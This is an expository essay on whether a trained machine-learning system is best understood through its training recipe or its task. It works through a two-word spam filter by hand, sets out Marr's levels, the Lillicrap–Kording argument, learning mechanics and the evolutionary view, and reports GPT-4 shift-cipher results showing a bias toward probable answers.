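# Whether understanding a machine-learning system requires explaining it in terms of its task

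## Describing a trained system by its training and by its task

Machine learning gets a computer to perform a task by adjusting numbers to fit examples, without anyone writing out the rules. An email provider that wants to filter spam could write rules by hand, such as blocking any message that mentions a prize. It could instead collect many messages that its users have already marked as spam or not spam, choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, and have a program tune those numbers until the formula's output mostly matches the users' marks. Nobody then has to work out what makes a message spam, but this also means that there may be nobody who knows what the tuned formula responds to.

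Researchers disagree about what it would take to understand a trained machine-learning system. An engineer can describe a spam filter by its training, giving its formula, the messages it was trained on, and the rule used to adjust its numbers. She can also describe it by what it does with mail, saying that it treats offers of money from strangers as suspicious and lets through anything that looks like office scheduling. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording have argued that for large neural networks, a compact account of the training may be about the best understanding available. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover a network's working steps from its weights and internal activity, expect that there is more to find. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what each kind of description contains, which is easier to see in a spam filter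 small enough to train by hand.

### From a task to an objective

The task is what people want done, and one can state it without mentioning training. A spam filter's task, for example, is to keep unwanted mail out of the inbox. An optimiser cannot work from that description, because it needs a quantity that a computer can calculate and reduce, usually called the objective or the loss. For a spam filter, the loss measures how badly the filter's verdicts disagree with the labels on the training messages.

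*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system, one built from many-layered neural networks, by four components. The architecture is the formula with its adjustable numbers, or parameters. The data are the examples. The objective scores the formula on the data. The learning rule determines how the parameters change, and it comes with a choice of starting values and settings. All four must be in place before training can start, and an account of a system in terms of them is its training description.

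The standard learning rule is gradient descent. For each parameter, the optimiser calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Then it moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The engineer sets the size of the step by choosing a number called the learning rate. Repeating the step many times usually lowers the loss. Training a large network involves more engineering, but this is the core of it.

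Simon and colleagues list the objective under the heading "task", and much of the field uses the word the same way. This is usually harmless, but it obscures the fact that the objective is only a proxy for what people want. For example, some users mark newsletters they signed up for as spam because they can't be bothered to cancel them. A filter that learns to block those newsletters does well on the objective, but its users could reasonably disagree about whether it does well on the task, and calculating the loss won't settle the question.

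### One step of training, by hand

Suppose the filter knows only two words, "prize" and "meeting", and gives each a weight. It uses logistic regression, one of the simplest learning formulas there is. To judge a message, the filter adds up the weights of the words that occur in it, which gives a score *z*, and turns the score into a probability of spam:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a spam probability *p* of 0.5, and higher scores give higher probabilities. The loss on a message is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The gradient for a word is *p* − *y* if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, where *y* is 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail.

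Both weights start at 0 and the learning rate is 1. The first message is spam and contains only the word "prize". Its score is 0, so the filter gives a probability of 0.5 that it is spam, and the loss is about 0.69. The gradient on the "prize" weight is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the new weight is 0 − 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5. If the same message arrives again, its score is 0.5, the filter gives a probability of about 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

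Now let an ordinary message arrive that contains only "meeting". The same arithmetic pushes the other weight down:

| Step | Message | Correct answer | Probability before | Gradients | New weights | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "prize" | spam | 0.50 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.62 |
| 2 | "meeting" | ordinary | 0.50 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.38 |

The columns of gradients and new weights make up the update record: the sequence of gradients and parameter changes during training, and nothing else.

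Suppose next that someone replaces the words with codes before training begins, so that "prize" becomes item 1, "meeting" becomes item 2, and the two possible answers become A and B. The numbers in the update record stay the same, but a person who has only that record can no longer tell that the filter learned about mail. A clinic might train the same formula to flag influenza from patients' notes, with "fever" where "prize" was and "sprain" where "meeting" was, and it would get exactly the same gradients and weights. The update record fits both tasks equally well, and any number of others.

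There is an obvious reply, and it is correct as far as it goes. Nobody proposes to understand a spam filter from its gradients alone. The training description includes the data, the data include the messages, and the messages are about prizes and meetings. Put the words back and anyone can see what two steps of training taught the filter. So it is a mistake to complain that a training description leaves the task out. The update record leaves it out, and so does the objective taken alone, since the clinic and the email provider minimise the very same logarithm. The task's content comes in with the data. (Even coded data keep some of it. With a big enough pile of coded messages, a patient person could see which codes turn up together and perhaps crack the code like a cipher. Two rows of gradients offer no such foothold.)

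This reply, however, requires anyone who claims to understand a system through its training to understand the data too. The two-word filter was trained on two messages, but a large language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a theory of training, grant that the data have "defied simple characterization" even though researchers can inspect every training sample.

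### Open to inspection and still hard to read

Simon and colleagues point out that nothing about the learning process is hidden. The equations of motion are in the code, and an experimenter can record every weight, gradient, loss value and activation (a number that one of the network's internal units produces as it processes an input). They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the same situation as a paradox, in which researchers have complete formal knowledge of a network and still do not understand it. They are like a physicist who can measure and move every atom in the atmosphere but has no idea why it rains.

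This point appeared earlier in sociologically minded work. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, looked at systems that classify and rank people and their affairs, such as spam filters, credit card fraud detection, search engines, loan and insurance decisions, and credit scores. She distinguished three reasons why such a system can be opaque. The first is that a company or state keeps its workings secret. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code even when it is available. The third is a mismatch between machine learning's optimisation over many dimensions at once and the reasoning and styles of interpretation that come naturally to humans.

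Disclosure can cure secrecy and teaching can cure illiteracy, but the mismatch remains even when a skilled reader has the entire training description, so it matters most here. Burrell gives two examples. The first is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person asked how she recognises an 8 might mention two closed loops, one on top of the other. The network's internal units do not divide the job into loops, bars and diagonal strokes, and pictures of what they respond to look like smudges. The second example is a spam filter, similar to the two-word one above, with a weight for each of a large number of words. A reader can look up the weight of any word. A person who reads a letter from a supposed foreign official with millions to share recognises a familiar kind of swindle. The filter adds up the weights of individual words, regardless of their order, and many of the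 words are bland. A reader can follow the sum without finding in it anything like the reason a person would give.

Burrell and Simon and colleagues hardly differ on the facts, although she calls the problem opacity and they say that opacity is not the problem. They are concerned with complexity, which is a property of the system, while she is concerned with a mismatch between the system and its reader. Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. An excellent equation for how the average loss falls during training would make much of the complexity manageable, but it might not help someone who wants to know why her letter went into the spam folder. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanics of learning will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". In a footnote, they invite the reader to try writing down a function that tells dogs from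 cats given the pixel values of a photograph, and remark that deep learning was invented because doing so is difficult.

### Two translations

"Interpreting" a network involves two jobs, though researchers often speak of it as one. Many arguments about understanding go wrong by substituting one job for the other.

One job is to get from the weights to a learned algorithm, meaning the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. For logistic regression this takes no work, because the algorithm is "add up the weights and convert the total to a probability". For a large network, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that without some interpretation one can only call the network's vectors its representations and the full run of arithmetic from input to output its algorithm. That description is accurate but doesn't help the reader understand the network.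 A useful description has to be shorter than the arithmetic and still match it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards for how closely an explanation must match a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if, on the inputs in question, the intermediate values it predicts at each layer are also close to the network's activations there. An explanation of the two-word filter can meet the first standard and fail the second. The filter can receive only four kinds of message (neither word, "prize" alone, "meeting" alone, both), so a table with four entries, 0.50, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.50, reproduces its behaviour completely. But the filter uses addition, not a table. Someone who mistook the table for its algorithm would get every output right but would be badly wrong about what happens if a third word is added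 to the vocabulary.

The other job is to relate the algorithm's internal variables to things in the world. The coded filter shows that this job can remain entirely undone even after the weights have been fully translated into an algorithm. The filter adds 0.5 if item 1 is present, subtracts 0.5 if item 2 is present, and converts the total. Someone who knows this can run the algorithm, check it, and predict its verdict on any input, yet have no idea what it is about.

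Nobody tells us in advance what the activations in a real network represent, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activation represents some property of the input. For example, a larger spam filter built as a neural network might contain a pattern of activity that seems related to offers of money.

- *Information.* The pattern must correlate with the property, well enough that a small separate classifier (a "probe") can tell from the pattern alone whether a message offers money.
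- *Use.* The network must rely on that information. If an experimenter removes it from the activations, the sorting of mail should get worse.
- *Misrepresentation.* The pattern must be able to be wrong. If the experimenter copies the activity from a message that offers money into the processing of a note about a dentist's appointment, the network should become more likely to treat the note as an offer of money.

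The test of use matters because a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. Together the tests are fairly demanding, but they still require judgement. Someone has to propose "offers money" as the property to test for and choose how to measure whether sorting gets worse. The measure could simply be the loss, but the property has to come from elsewhere, in practice from a person who already knows something about mail.

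A researcher can also partly succeed at the algorithm-to-world job while failing at the other. A pattern may pass all three tests even though the researcher can't explain how the network computes it from the words, or what the later layers do with it. This is common, and it is a different kind of partial knowledge from having the coded algorithm without the key.

Whether we need to look inside a network is a separate question from whether we must explain it in terms of its task. If the same training description is compatible with several learned algorithms, we have a reason to look inside the network to find out which one it has. But the answer may not need to mention spam, since items 1 and 2 might be enough. Conversely, even if an explanation must mention spam, we may not need to look inside the network, because a careful study of how it classifies mail might provide that explanation.

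### Marr's levels, and where to put a neural network

Many authors try to organize these descriptions with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in his book *Vision* (1982) that one can study any information-processing machine at three levels. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level concerns how a physical system carries out those steps.

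*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) retells Marr's own example of a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the goods are rung up in. Expectations like this determine that the machine should compute addition, regardless of how it carries a digit or whether it runs on gears or chips. In another example, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about assessing consciousness in AI, notes that the same sorting algorithm can be run in Python on a laptop, in C++ on another machine, or by a person with a stack of index cards.

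For cash registers nobody quarrels over what goes where. For neural networks the authors diverge, and by more than a shade of emphasis.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the multiplication of matrices by the network's weights, and the hardware that performs it, at Marr's implementation level, where "we know essentially all there is to know formally". In their account, mechanistic interpretability looks for explanations at the two levels above, the algorithmic and the computational. This is in some tension with their definition of the field, which contrasts the causal explanations it seeks with explanations by purpose, such as "the heart is for pumping blood", since Marr's computational level asks for the goal of a computation. Simon and colleagues describe a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning, which they call roughly analogous to Marr's levels. The physics is the study of training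 dynamics, the biology is mechanistic interpretability, and the psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level because they consider it the one part of the system that humans explicitly define and so understand well. They place circuits and the other usual findings of mechanistic interpretability at the implementation level, one level lower than the other two papers do, and assign behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people to the algorithmic level.

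An older proposal, *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), applies all three levels to the learning process rather than to the finished network. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, its example is a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The computational level is choosing actions to maximise reward, the algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and the implementation level is the architecture, the optimiser and the other settings.

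| | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Goal and logic of the network's computation | The network's representations and steps | Matrix multiplication, hardware |
| Simon and colleagues | Capabilities, personality, goals | Mechanisms that interpretability recovers | Dynamics of training |
| Ku and colleagues | Training objective and the ideal solution to it | Representations and processes, inferred from behaviour | Artificial neurons, circuits, population activity |
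| *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* | Mapping observations to actions that maximise reward | Learning algorithm | Architecture, optimiser, settings |

This is partly because the conventions are young. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) called Marr's levels "far from commonplace" among machine learning researchers. A better explanation for the disorder is that Marr's scheme describes a machine that already exists and has no level for how the machine came to be. A cash register was designed by someone who knew what addition was, whereas a trained network was shaped by a history of updates. Researchers who want to include that history put it at the top if they think of the objective as the problem the network solves, at the bottom if they think of training as the underlying physics, or across the whole scheme. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding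 framework, revised*, set out to update Marr's framework after thirty years and, as *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* reports, made learning a level of its own. That seems the tidiest solution, though none of the more recent assignments in the table follows it.

Even at the computational level, explanations differ depending on which part of the training an author has in mind. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) appeals to the content of the data by including the systems that networks learn to approximate, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics. Ku and colleagues appeal to the objective, which for a language model is predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). That objective would be the same if every token were given only as a code, without the text it stood for.

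Understanding the spam filter "at the computational level" could mean knowing that it is trained to minimise a logarithmic loss on marked messages, which is decided before training begins. It could also mean knowing what the trained filter classifies as unwanted mail, which would take investigation to find out.

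## The view that the training recipe is the best understanding available

Finding out what a trained filter treats as unwanted mail is useful only if the answer is simple enough for a person to understand. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it will be for large networks. In a short 2019 paper, they argued that such a network is much easier to understand through a description of its training, which researchers often call its recipe, than through anything found in its weights.

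This view rests on a premise that many people hold in some form, that to understand something is to have a compact description of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) opens with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has made the idea more exact. As *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his account, one person understands a target better than another if she can generate more information about it from less memorised information.

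Lillicrap and Kording then compare two descriptions of an object-recognition network. The code that defines and trains it is fewer than 100 lines long. The trained network has millions of weights, which contain what it has learned about many kinds of object in all sorts of scenes. The code is therefore a far more compact description than the weights.

The training recipe is the best understanding available unless somebody can shrink the weights into something short enough to read. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough to play it competently. The rules of Go also fit on a page, yet people who have studied it for decades can't write a short list of instructions that would make the reader a strong player, and there may be no such list. Recognising objects is probably more like Go. Cats, kettles and traffic lights look the way they do for thousands of unrelated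 reasons, so a network that recognises all of them has to store a great many particulars. Engineers do compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and Lillicrap and Kording appeal to how far that compression gets. But a network of ten million weights that shrinks a hundredfold still has a hundred thousand, which is too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

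*Why We Care About Understanding* quotes a 2023 remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that anyone who compresses data really well must extract "all the hidden secrets which exist in it". If he is right, a well-trained network is already a compressed version of its training data, and compressing it further shouldn't be expected to achieve much. But the network would also contain those secrets, which is a good reason to keep looking for them.

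The last step of the argument is that the recipe is more useful to someone who wants to change the system. To get a network that recognises mushrooms, an engineer swaps the photographs and labels and trains again. She wouldn't know where to begin if she had to rewrite the weights by hand. This was truer in 2019 than it is now. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how researchers traced the retrieval of facts to particular middle layers of GPT models and could then edit the models directly. Still, altering a fact is a much smaller change than teaching a network to recognise mushrooms.

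Lillicrap and Kording concede that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language", somewhere between code and weights, for describing what a network has learned. They also concede that someone who has the whole training recipe still doesn't know how the network tells a cat from a dog.

### What the hundred lines leave out

Conceding the cat and the dog is a large concession, because people built the network to tell such things apart. The hundred-line recipe is short because it leaves out the photographs. As the two-word spam filter showed, the task enters a training description through the data, so the full recipe for an ImageNet network includes over a million labelled pictures, and nobody has a compact account of those. Some sceptics say the field needs a theory of data rather than a theory of deep learning, but Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both.

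Go is an exception. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so the code and the rules of Go are nearly the whole recipe. In principle, anyone who ran the same program with the same random numbers would get the same weights. Those weights are therefore compressible in the mathematician's sense, because a short program generates them. But the program doesn't help a person understand why the network prefers one move to another. She can apply three rules for tic-tac-toe in her head, but she would have to run AlphaGo Zero's training for days on specialised hardware before she learned anything about a single position. By Wilkenfeld's standard, someone who has memorised the code can't generate much from it. A description has to be usable as well as short, and the argument from compactness shows only that the recipe is short.

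The scope of the description also matters. Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns everything a network has learned, whereas Wilkenfeld's account concerns the understanding of some target, which can be small. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. Whether the chase succeeds depends mostly on whether a stone of the fleeing player's colour lies in its path. This is a short, correct account of one thing strong players know, even though nobody can briefly describe everything they know. Similarly, there may be no useful summary of the weights in a spam filter with a vocabulary of fifty thousand words, yet an engineer might be able to show that a particular message went into the spam folder because of six of those words.

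A network that can't be compressed as a whole may still have parts that can be explained briefly. But some behaviours may depend on small contributions from so many weights that any short explanation would be wrong too often to be useful. Telling cats from dogs could well be one of them. The only way to find out which behaviours have a short explanation is to look for one, and researchers have already worked out the steps that networks use to produce some behaviours.

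### Gases and folding proteins

One objection to this view comes from the physics of gases. A litre of air contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how hard the air will push on a piston, without tracking individual molecules. A few bulk variables might describe a network too. Lillicrap and Kording answer that a gas is a favourable case, because a few such variables suffice for the predictions people want to make about it. A trained network is unlikely to be so easy to summarize, because its weights are not interchangeable in the way that nitrogen molecules are. Swapping two weights at random may erase something the network had learned.

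Simon and colleagues find the comparison more promising. They hope for a science called "learning mechanics", with statistical mechanics as one of its models, and expect it to deal mainly in coarse aggregate quantities. The best example is the loss, which falls in a regular way as networks, datasets and computing budgets grow. Companies forecast it before they commit to an expensive training run. This is compatible with what Lillicrap and Kording wrote, because although a few bulk variables predict the average loss quite well, nobody has found a few that predict whether a network will call a particular animal a cat.

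The worry that some problems have no simple solution is much older than deep learning. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided information-processing problems by the kind of theory they allow. A problem has a Type 1 theory if one can state what is to be computed and why, independently of any procedure for computing it. The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, has a Type 1 theory, and an engineer can compute it with a fast serial algorithm or with an arrangement of coherent light. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory, because solving them takes many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr suggested protein folding as an example. As a protein chain moves, only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the possible interactions may matter at some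 point. A theory that simplifies by leaving interactions out will therefore fail. The most promising work at the time simulated the whole process in detail until the chain settled.

This is very close to Lillicrap and Kording's picture of a trained network, with weights in place of amino acids. Marr, however, gave a reason not to give up early. Although a researcher who finds a Type 1 theory knows that she has one, she can't conclude from failing to find one that none exists. A large, clumsy program may work because of a few crucial decisions that are hard to pick out from the minor ones its makers also had to make. Marr also thought of the two types as ends of a spectrum, and expected vision to be a mixture of tidy and untidy parts.

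Marr was also wary of theories that are too tidy. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two visual textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz found patterns that differed in those statistics and still looked the same. Marr suspected that people tell textures apart using several rather messy grouping processes, and that the theory only approximated their combined effect. He noted that a theory may be right about performance very often and still be quite different in nature from the true explanation. Similarly, a neat algorithm may match a network's behaviour without being how the network produces it.

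Neural networks, the best known being AlphaFold, now predict the shapes of many proteins from their sequences, and their makers did not first have to find the simplified theory of protein folding that Marr thought might not exist. But their training does show some order. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a science of training, describes what happened when researchers trained OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2. The network seemed to learn the dimensions of space one after another. Its early predictions were roughly what one gets by flattening the final predicted shape into fewer dimensions with as little loss as possible. This illustrates Lillicrap and Kording's view well, since the solution is a mass of weights but the learning of it has a simple description. Biderman and colleagues say it is an open problem whether any existing theory of training could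 have predicted the pattern.

### The same proposal for brains

Lillicrap and Kording also applied their argument to brains. They conjectured that the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the connections and responses that result. An earlier paper that Kording co-wrote, *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016), observed that neuroscientists studied detailed codes and circuits, while machine-learning engineers mostly left such details to the optimisation of a cost function, or objective. It hypothesised that brains optimise cost functions too, and that these differ between brain regions and change over development.

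In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and colleagues turned this into a research programme. They proposed studying the brain through its objectives, learning rules and architecture, the three things an engineer specifies for an artificial network. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) adds the statistics of the data as a fourth ingredient and matches each ingredient to a question about the brain. For example, knowing the objective should help explain why neurons in a given region respond to some things and not others.

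An engineer has the recipe for her network because she wrote it, but a neuroscientist has to infer the brain's recipe from a finished brain. The neuroscientist can train networks in various ways and check which of them respond to pictures as the brain does, but this check may not distinguish very well between recipes. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well, and takes this as a reason not to treat any single objective as the brain's sole principle.

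The result is also a problem for the view that the recipe explains finished artificial networks. If very different recipes lead to much the same representations, the details of any one recipe can't explain them. Simon and colleagues review many reports that networks with different architectures and objectives develop similar representations, and cite recent evidence that the similarity comes from structure in the data. They add that how similar two networks look depends a lot on how one measures it. If that is right, most of the explanation lies in the data, the one part of the recipe that nobody can write down in a hundred lines.

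### Having a recipe and knowing why it works

Ierusalem and Senin (2019) proposed a stricter test in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a reply that appeared three months after Lillicrap and Kording's paper. They wrote that you understand neural networks when somebody tells you that the best model for a task has 100 layers and you can answer that 101 would be better. The test is flippant, but the appeal to short code does overlook that people can follow a training recipe without knowing why it works. Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

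Learning mechanics is an attempt to change this. Simon and colleagues want an intuitive, useful theory that starts from first principles, makes quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and covers the training process, the network's internal representations and its final weights together. The theory should also be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops applying, and it shouldn't try to describe everything, since a map that showed every detail of the world would be as big as the world. Among other things, they hope it will lead to far less trial and error over settings such as the learning rate, better tools for designing datasets, and firmer foundations for work on AI safety.

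Theory already helps with one part of the training recipe, choosing the learning rate. When a network is set up in the usual way, the best learning rate changes with the network's width, so an engineer who widens the network has to search for it again. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width so that the network keeps learning useful features. An engineer who follows their scheme can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. The mathematics strictly concerns infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain how well the method works on real ones.

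This kind of understanding explains why a number in the recipe should have the value it has, which Lillicrap and Kording's did not. It is about training, though, and doesn't explain what the network has learned about dogs. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and leave questions of meaning largely to mechanistic interpretability.

Biderman and colleagues want the study of training to explain particular behaviours. They complain that researchers mostly ask why a finished model gave a certain output for a certain input, when they should ask why the model developed the behaviour at all. An answer to that question could apply to any model the same process produces. They call the prevailing attitude "fix it in post", a phrase from film production. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 responded to prompts such as "CEO" with pictures of mostly white men, the company secretly added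 words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more diverse but did not remove the bias from the network.

They propose to measure progress towards a theory by what it enables people to do:

- *Predict training.* Researchers can forecast a property of a model from its training set-up before the run finishes, and ideally before it starts.
- *Intervene in training.* They can recognise that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirect it while it is still under way.
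- *Design training.* They can decide on the properties they want and construct a procedure that reliably produces them.

Researchers can routinely predict a model's loss from its training recipe, but they can predict nearly everything else only in some cases. Memorisation is one of the better cases. Researchers working with Pythia, a family of openly released language models, guessed that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later experiments with better methods showed that the guess was right. Even so, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise without training it.

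Researchers have barely begun to design training recipes that produce a chosen behaviour. Suppose a company wants its image generator to draw women in a given profession as often as official statistics find them there. According to Biderman and colleagues, the natural approach of giving women the same share of the training pictures doesn't work, and neither does any other current training method. The example weakens the claim that the recipe is the better means of changing a system. An engineer who has the recipe can change it, but often she can't predict how the change will affect the behaviour she cares about.

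Biderman and colleagues distinguish the three abilities from understanding. Someone might forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it, or find a good procedure by searching through enough configurations. A theory should provide these abilities, but people can have them without one. For example, the laws that forecast the loss contain exponents that determine how fast it falls, and these exponents come from measurement. Simon and colleagues list deriving them in advance as an unsolved problem. A curve with two or three fitted numbers is about as compact as a description can get. If such a curve can leave people without an explanation, then compactness isn't enough for understanding, and Lillicrap and Kording's opening premise is incomplete.

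### The comparison with evolution

Naomi Saphra, one of Biderman's co-authors, has defended the study of training by comparing it with evolution. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she recalls that Europeans once thought a cuckoo greatly honoured another bird by laying an egg in its nest, because the host could then show Christian hospitality. Without the evolutionary history, it is hard to see that the cuckoo is exploiting the host. Saphra thinks that researchers who look only at the finished network are liable to tell equally pleasing but false stories. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent.

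One of her examples comes from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats, but when experimenters prevented such neurons from forming during training, the network performed better. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that explained these neurons as leftovers from early training, like the human tailbone. An experimenter who only had the finished network could have switched one of them off, but Saphra doubts that this would show whether the network needs it. The neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so switching it off can do damage for reasons unrelated to the role the experimenter had in mind.

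A model's training history can also support an explanation. In one type of language model, an internal structure that tracks syntax appears suddenly, and immediately afterwards the model gets much better at difficult points of grammar. Researchers changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. This is better evidence than either the structure or the skill would be if observed only at the end of training.

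Lillicrap and Kording recommend the code because the weights are too hard to read. Saphra instead wants researchers to read the weights more often, by running the same analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. Companies rarely share their checkpoints, even with researchers who get some access to a model's internals. Saphra also acknowledges that watching a network train can't replace experiments for finding out what causes what, and that some simple facts can be known without any history. People knew that eyes see, for example, long before anyone had heard of natural selection.

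An evolutionary explanation also needs a description of what the animals are doing. Biologists explain the cuckoo's egg by working out who feeds whom and whose chicks survive. A table of gene frequencies for every generation of cuckoos would record the same history, but nobody could tell from the table alone that it had anything to do with nests, just as nobody could tell from the spam filter's gradients that it had anything to do with mail. Saphra and her colleagues likewise need the vocabulary of the task when they explain a network by its history, because they describe how it came to handle syntax or to pick out cats.

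## The view that the training objective is the problem the system solves

Some researchers want to explain a trained network by asking what problem it was trained to solve and what a good solution would look like. That problem may differ from the one its users have. People ask a language model for a translation, a computer program or the answer to a sum, but for most of its training the model had to predict the next token of existing text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that when a language model does mathematics, we should see it as a next-word predictor that somebody is using to solve maths problems.

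Proponents call this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and take it from the study of animals and people. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and finds them again months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on stored seeds. Anyone who knew how the two birds feed could have guessed this without examining either brain. The approach is most useful when a system's present use differs from its original problem. For example, people's bad backs are hard to explain if the spine is seen only as equipment for walking upright, but easier to explain given that it evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

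Following the psychologist John Anderson, McCoy and colleagues describe a system's problem by its goal, its environment and the limits on its computation. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, the text of the Internet, and what a Transformer (the usual architecture for language models) can compute. The problem therefore covers more than the loss. Lillicrap and Kording would include much the same things in the training recipe, but McCoy and colleagues add a way to reason from the recipe to predictions about behaviour, including mistakes that a user would never expect.

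### Why likely answers should be easier

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which online forums use to hide spoilers, "owl" becomes "bjy". To decode a message, you move every letter back 13 places, so it shouldn't matter whether the message is ordinary English or nonsense.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter to a language model. Training pushes the model towards the most probable continuation of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given a coded message is proportional to a product of two factors:

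P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how probable the coded message would be if this were the answer. The second is how common the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the message. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second makes no difference. But a trained network's probabilities are hardly ever exactly zero, so several answers remain possible, and being common makes an answer more probable.

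Some invented numbers illustrate how large this advantage can be. Suppose the hidden sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl". A model that has learned the cipher fairly well might treat the letters "bjy" as 90 times as probable if the word is "owl" than if it is "own". But after "a bridge of their", "own" might be 10,000 times as common as "owl" in ordinary text. The model would then favour "own" by more than 100 to 1.

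To test the prediction, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service. They made a second set by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, and a third by shuffling the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%.

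They also changed single words in ordinary sentences so that the correct answer contained an unlikely word a letter or two different from a likely one. GPT-4 produced the likely word more often than the correct one. For example, it changed "their owl" to "their own", "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others", and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". These errors are better evidence than the overall scores because the theory predicted which wrong answers would appear as well as how many.

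A person who only half remembered the cipher might also guess "own", so these mistakes could come from any system that has learned what English usually looks like. But McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a model would do better at tasks that are common in Internet text than at equally simple tasks that are rare, and the results of those tests look much less human. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode the first two by counting along the alphabet could decode the third the same way. GPT-4 was also much better at sorting words into alphabetical order (80%) than into reverse alphabetical order (32%), which people write about far less. It sorted numbers about equally well in either direction, and people write about both of those orders about equally often.

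GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may contain a different mix of documents. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by controlling how often tasks appear. It mixes a comparison task and modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) into the training text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. So frequency matters, but someone who knows only the objective and the data can't tell how rare a task can be before a given network fails to learn it.

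### The same prediction in newer models

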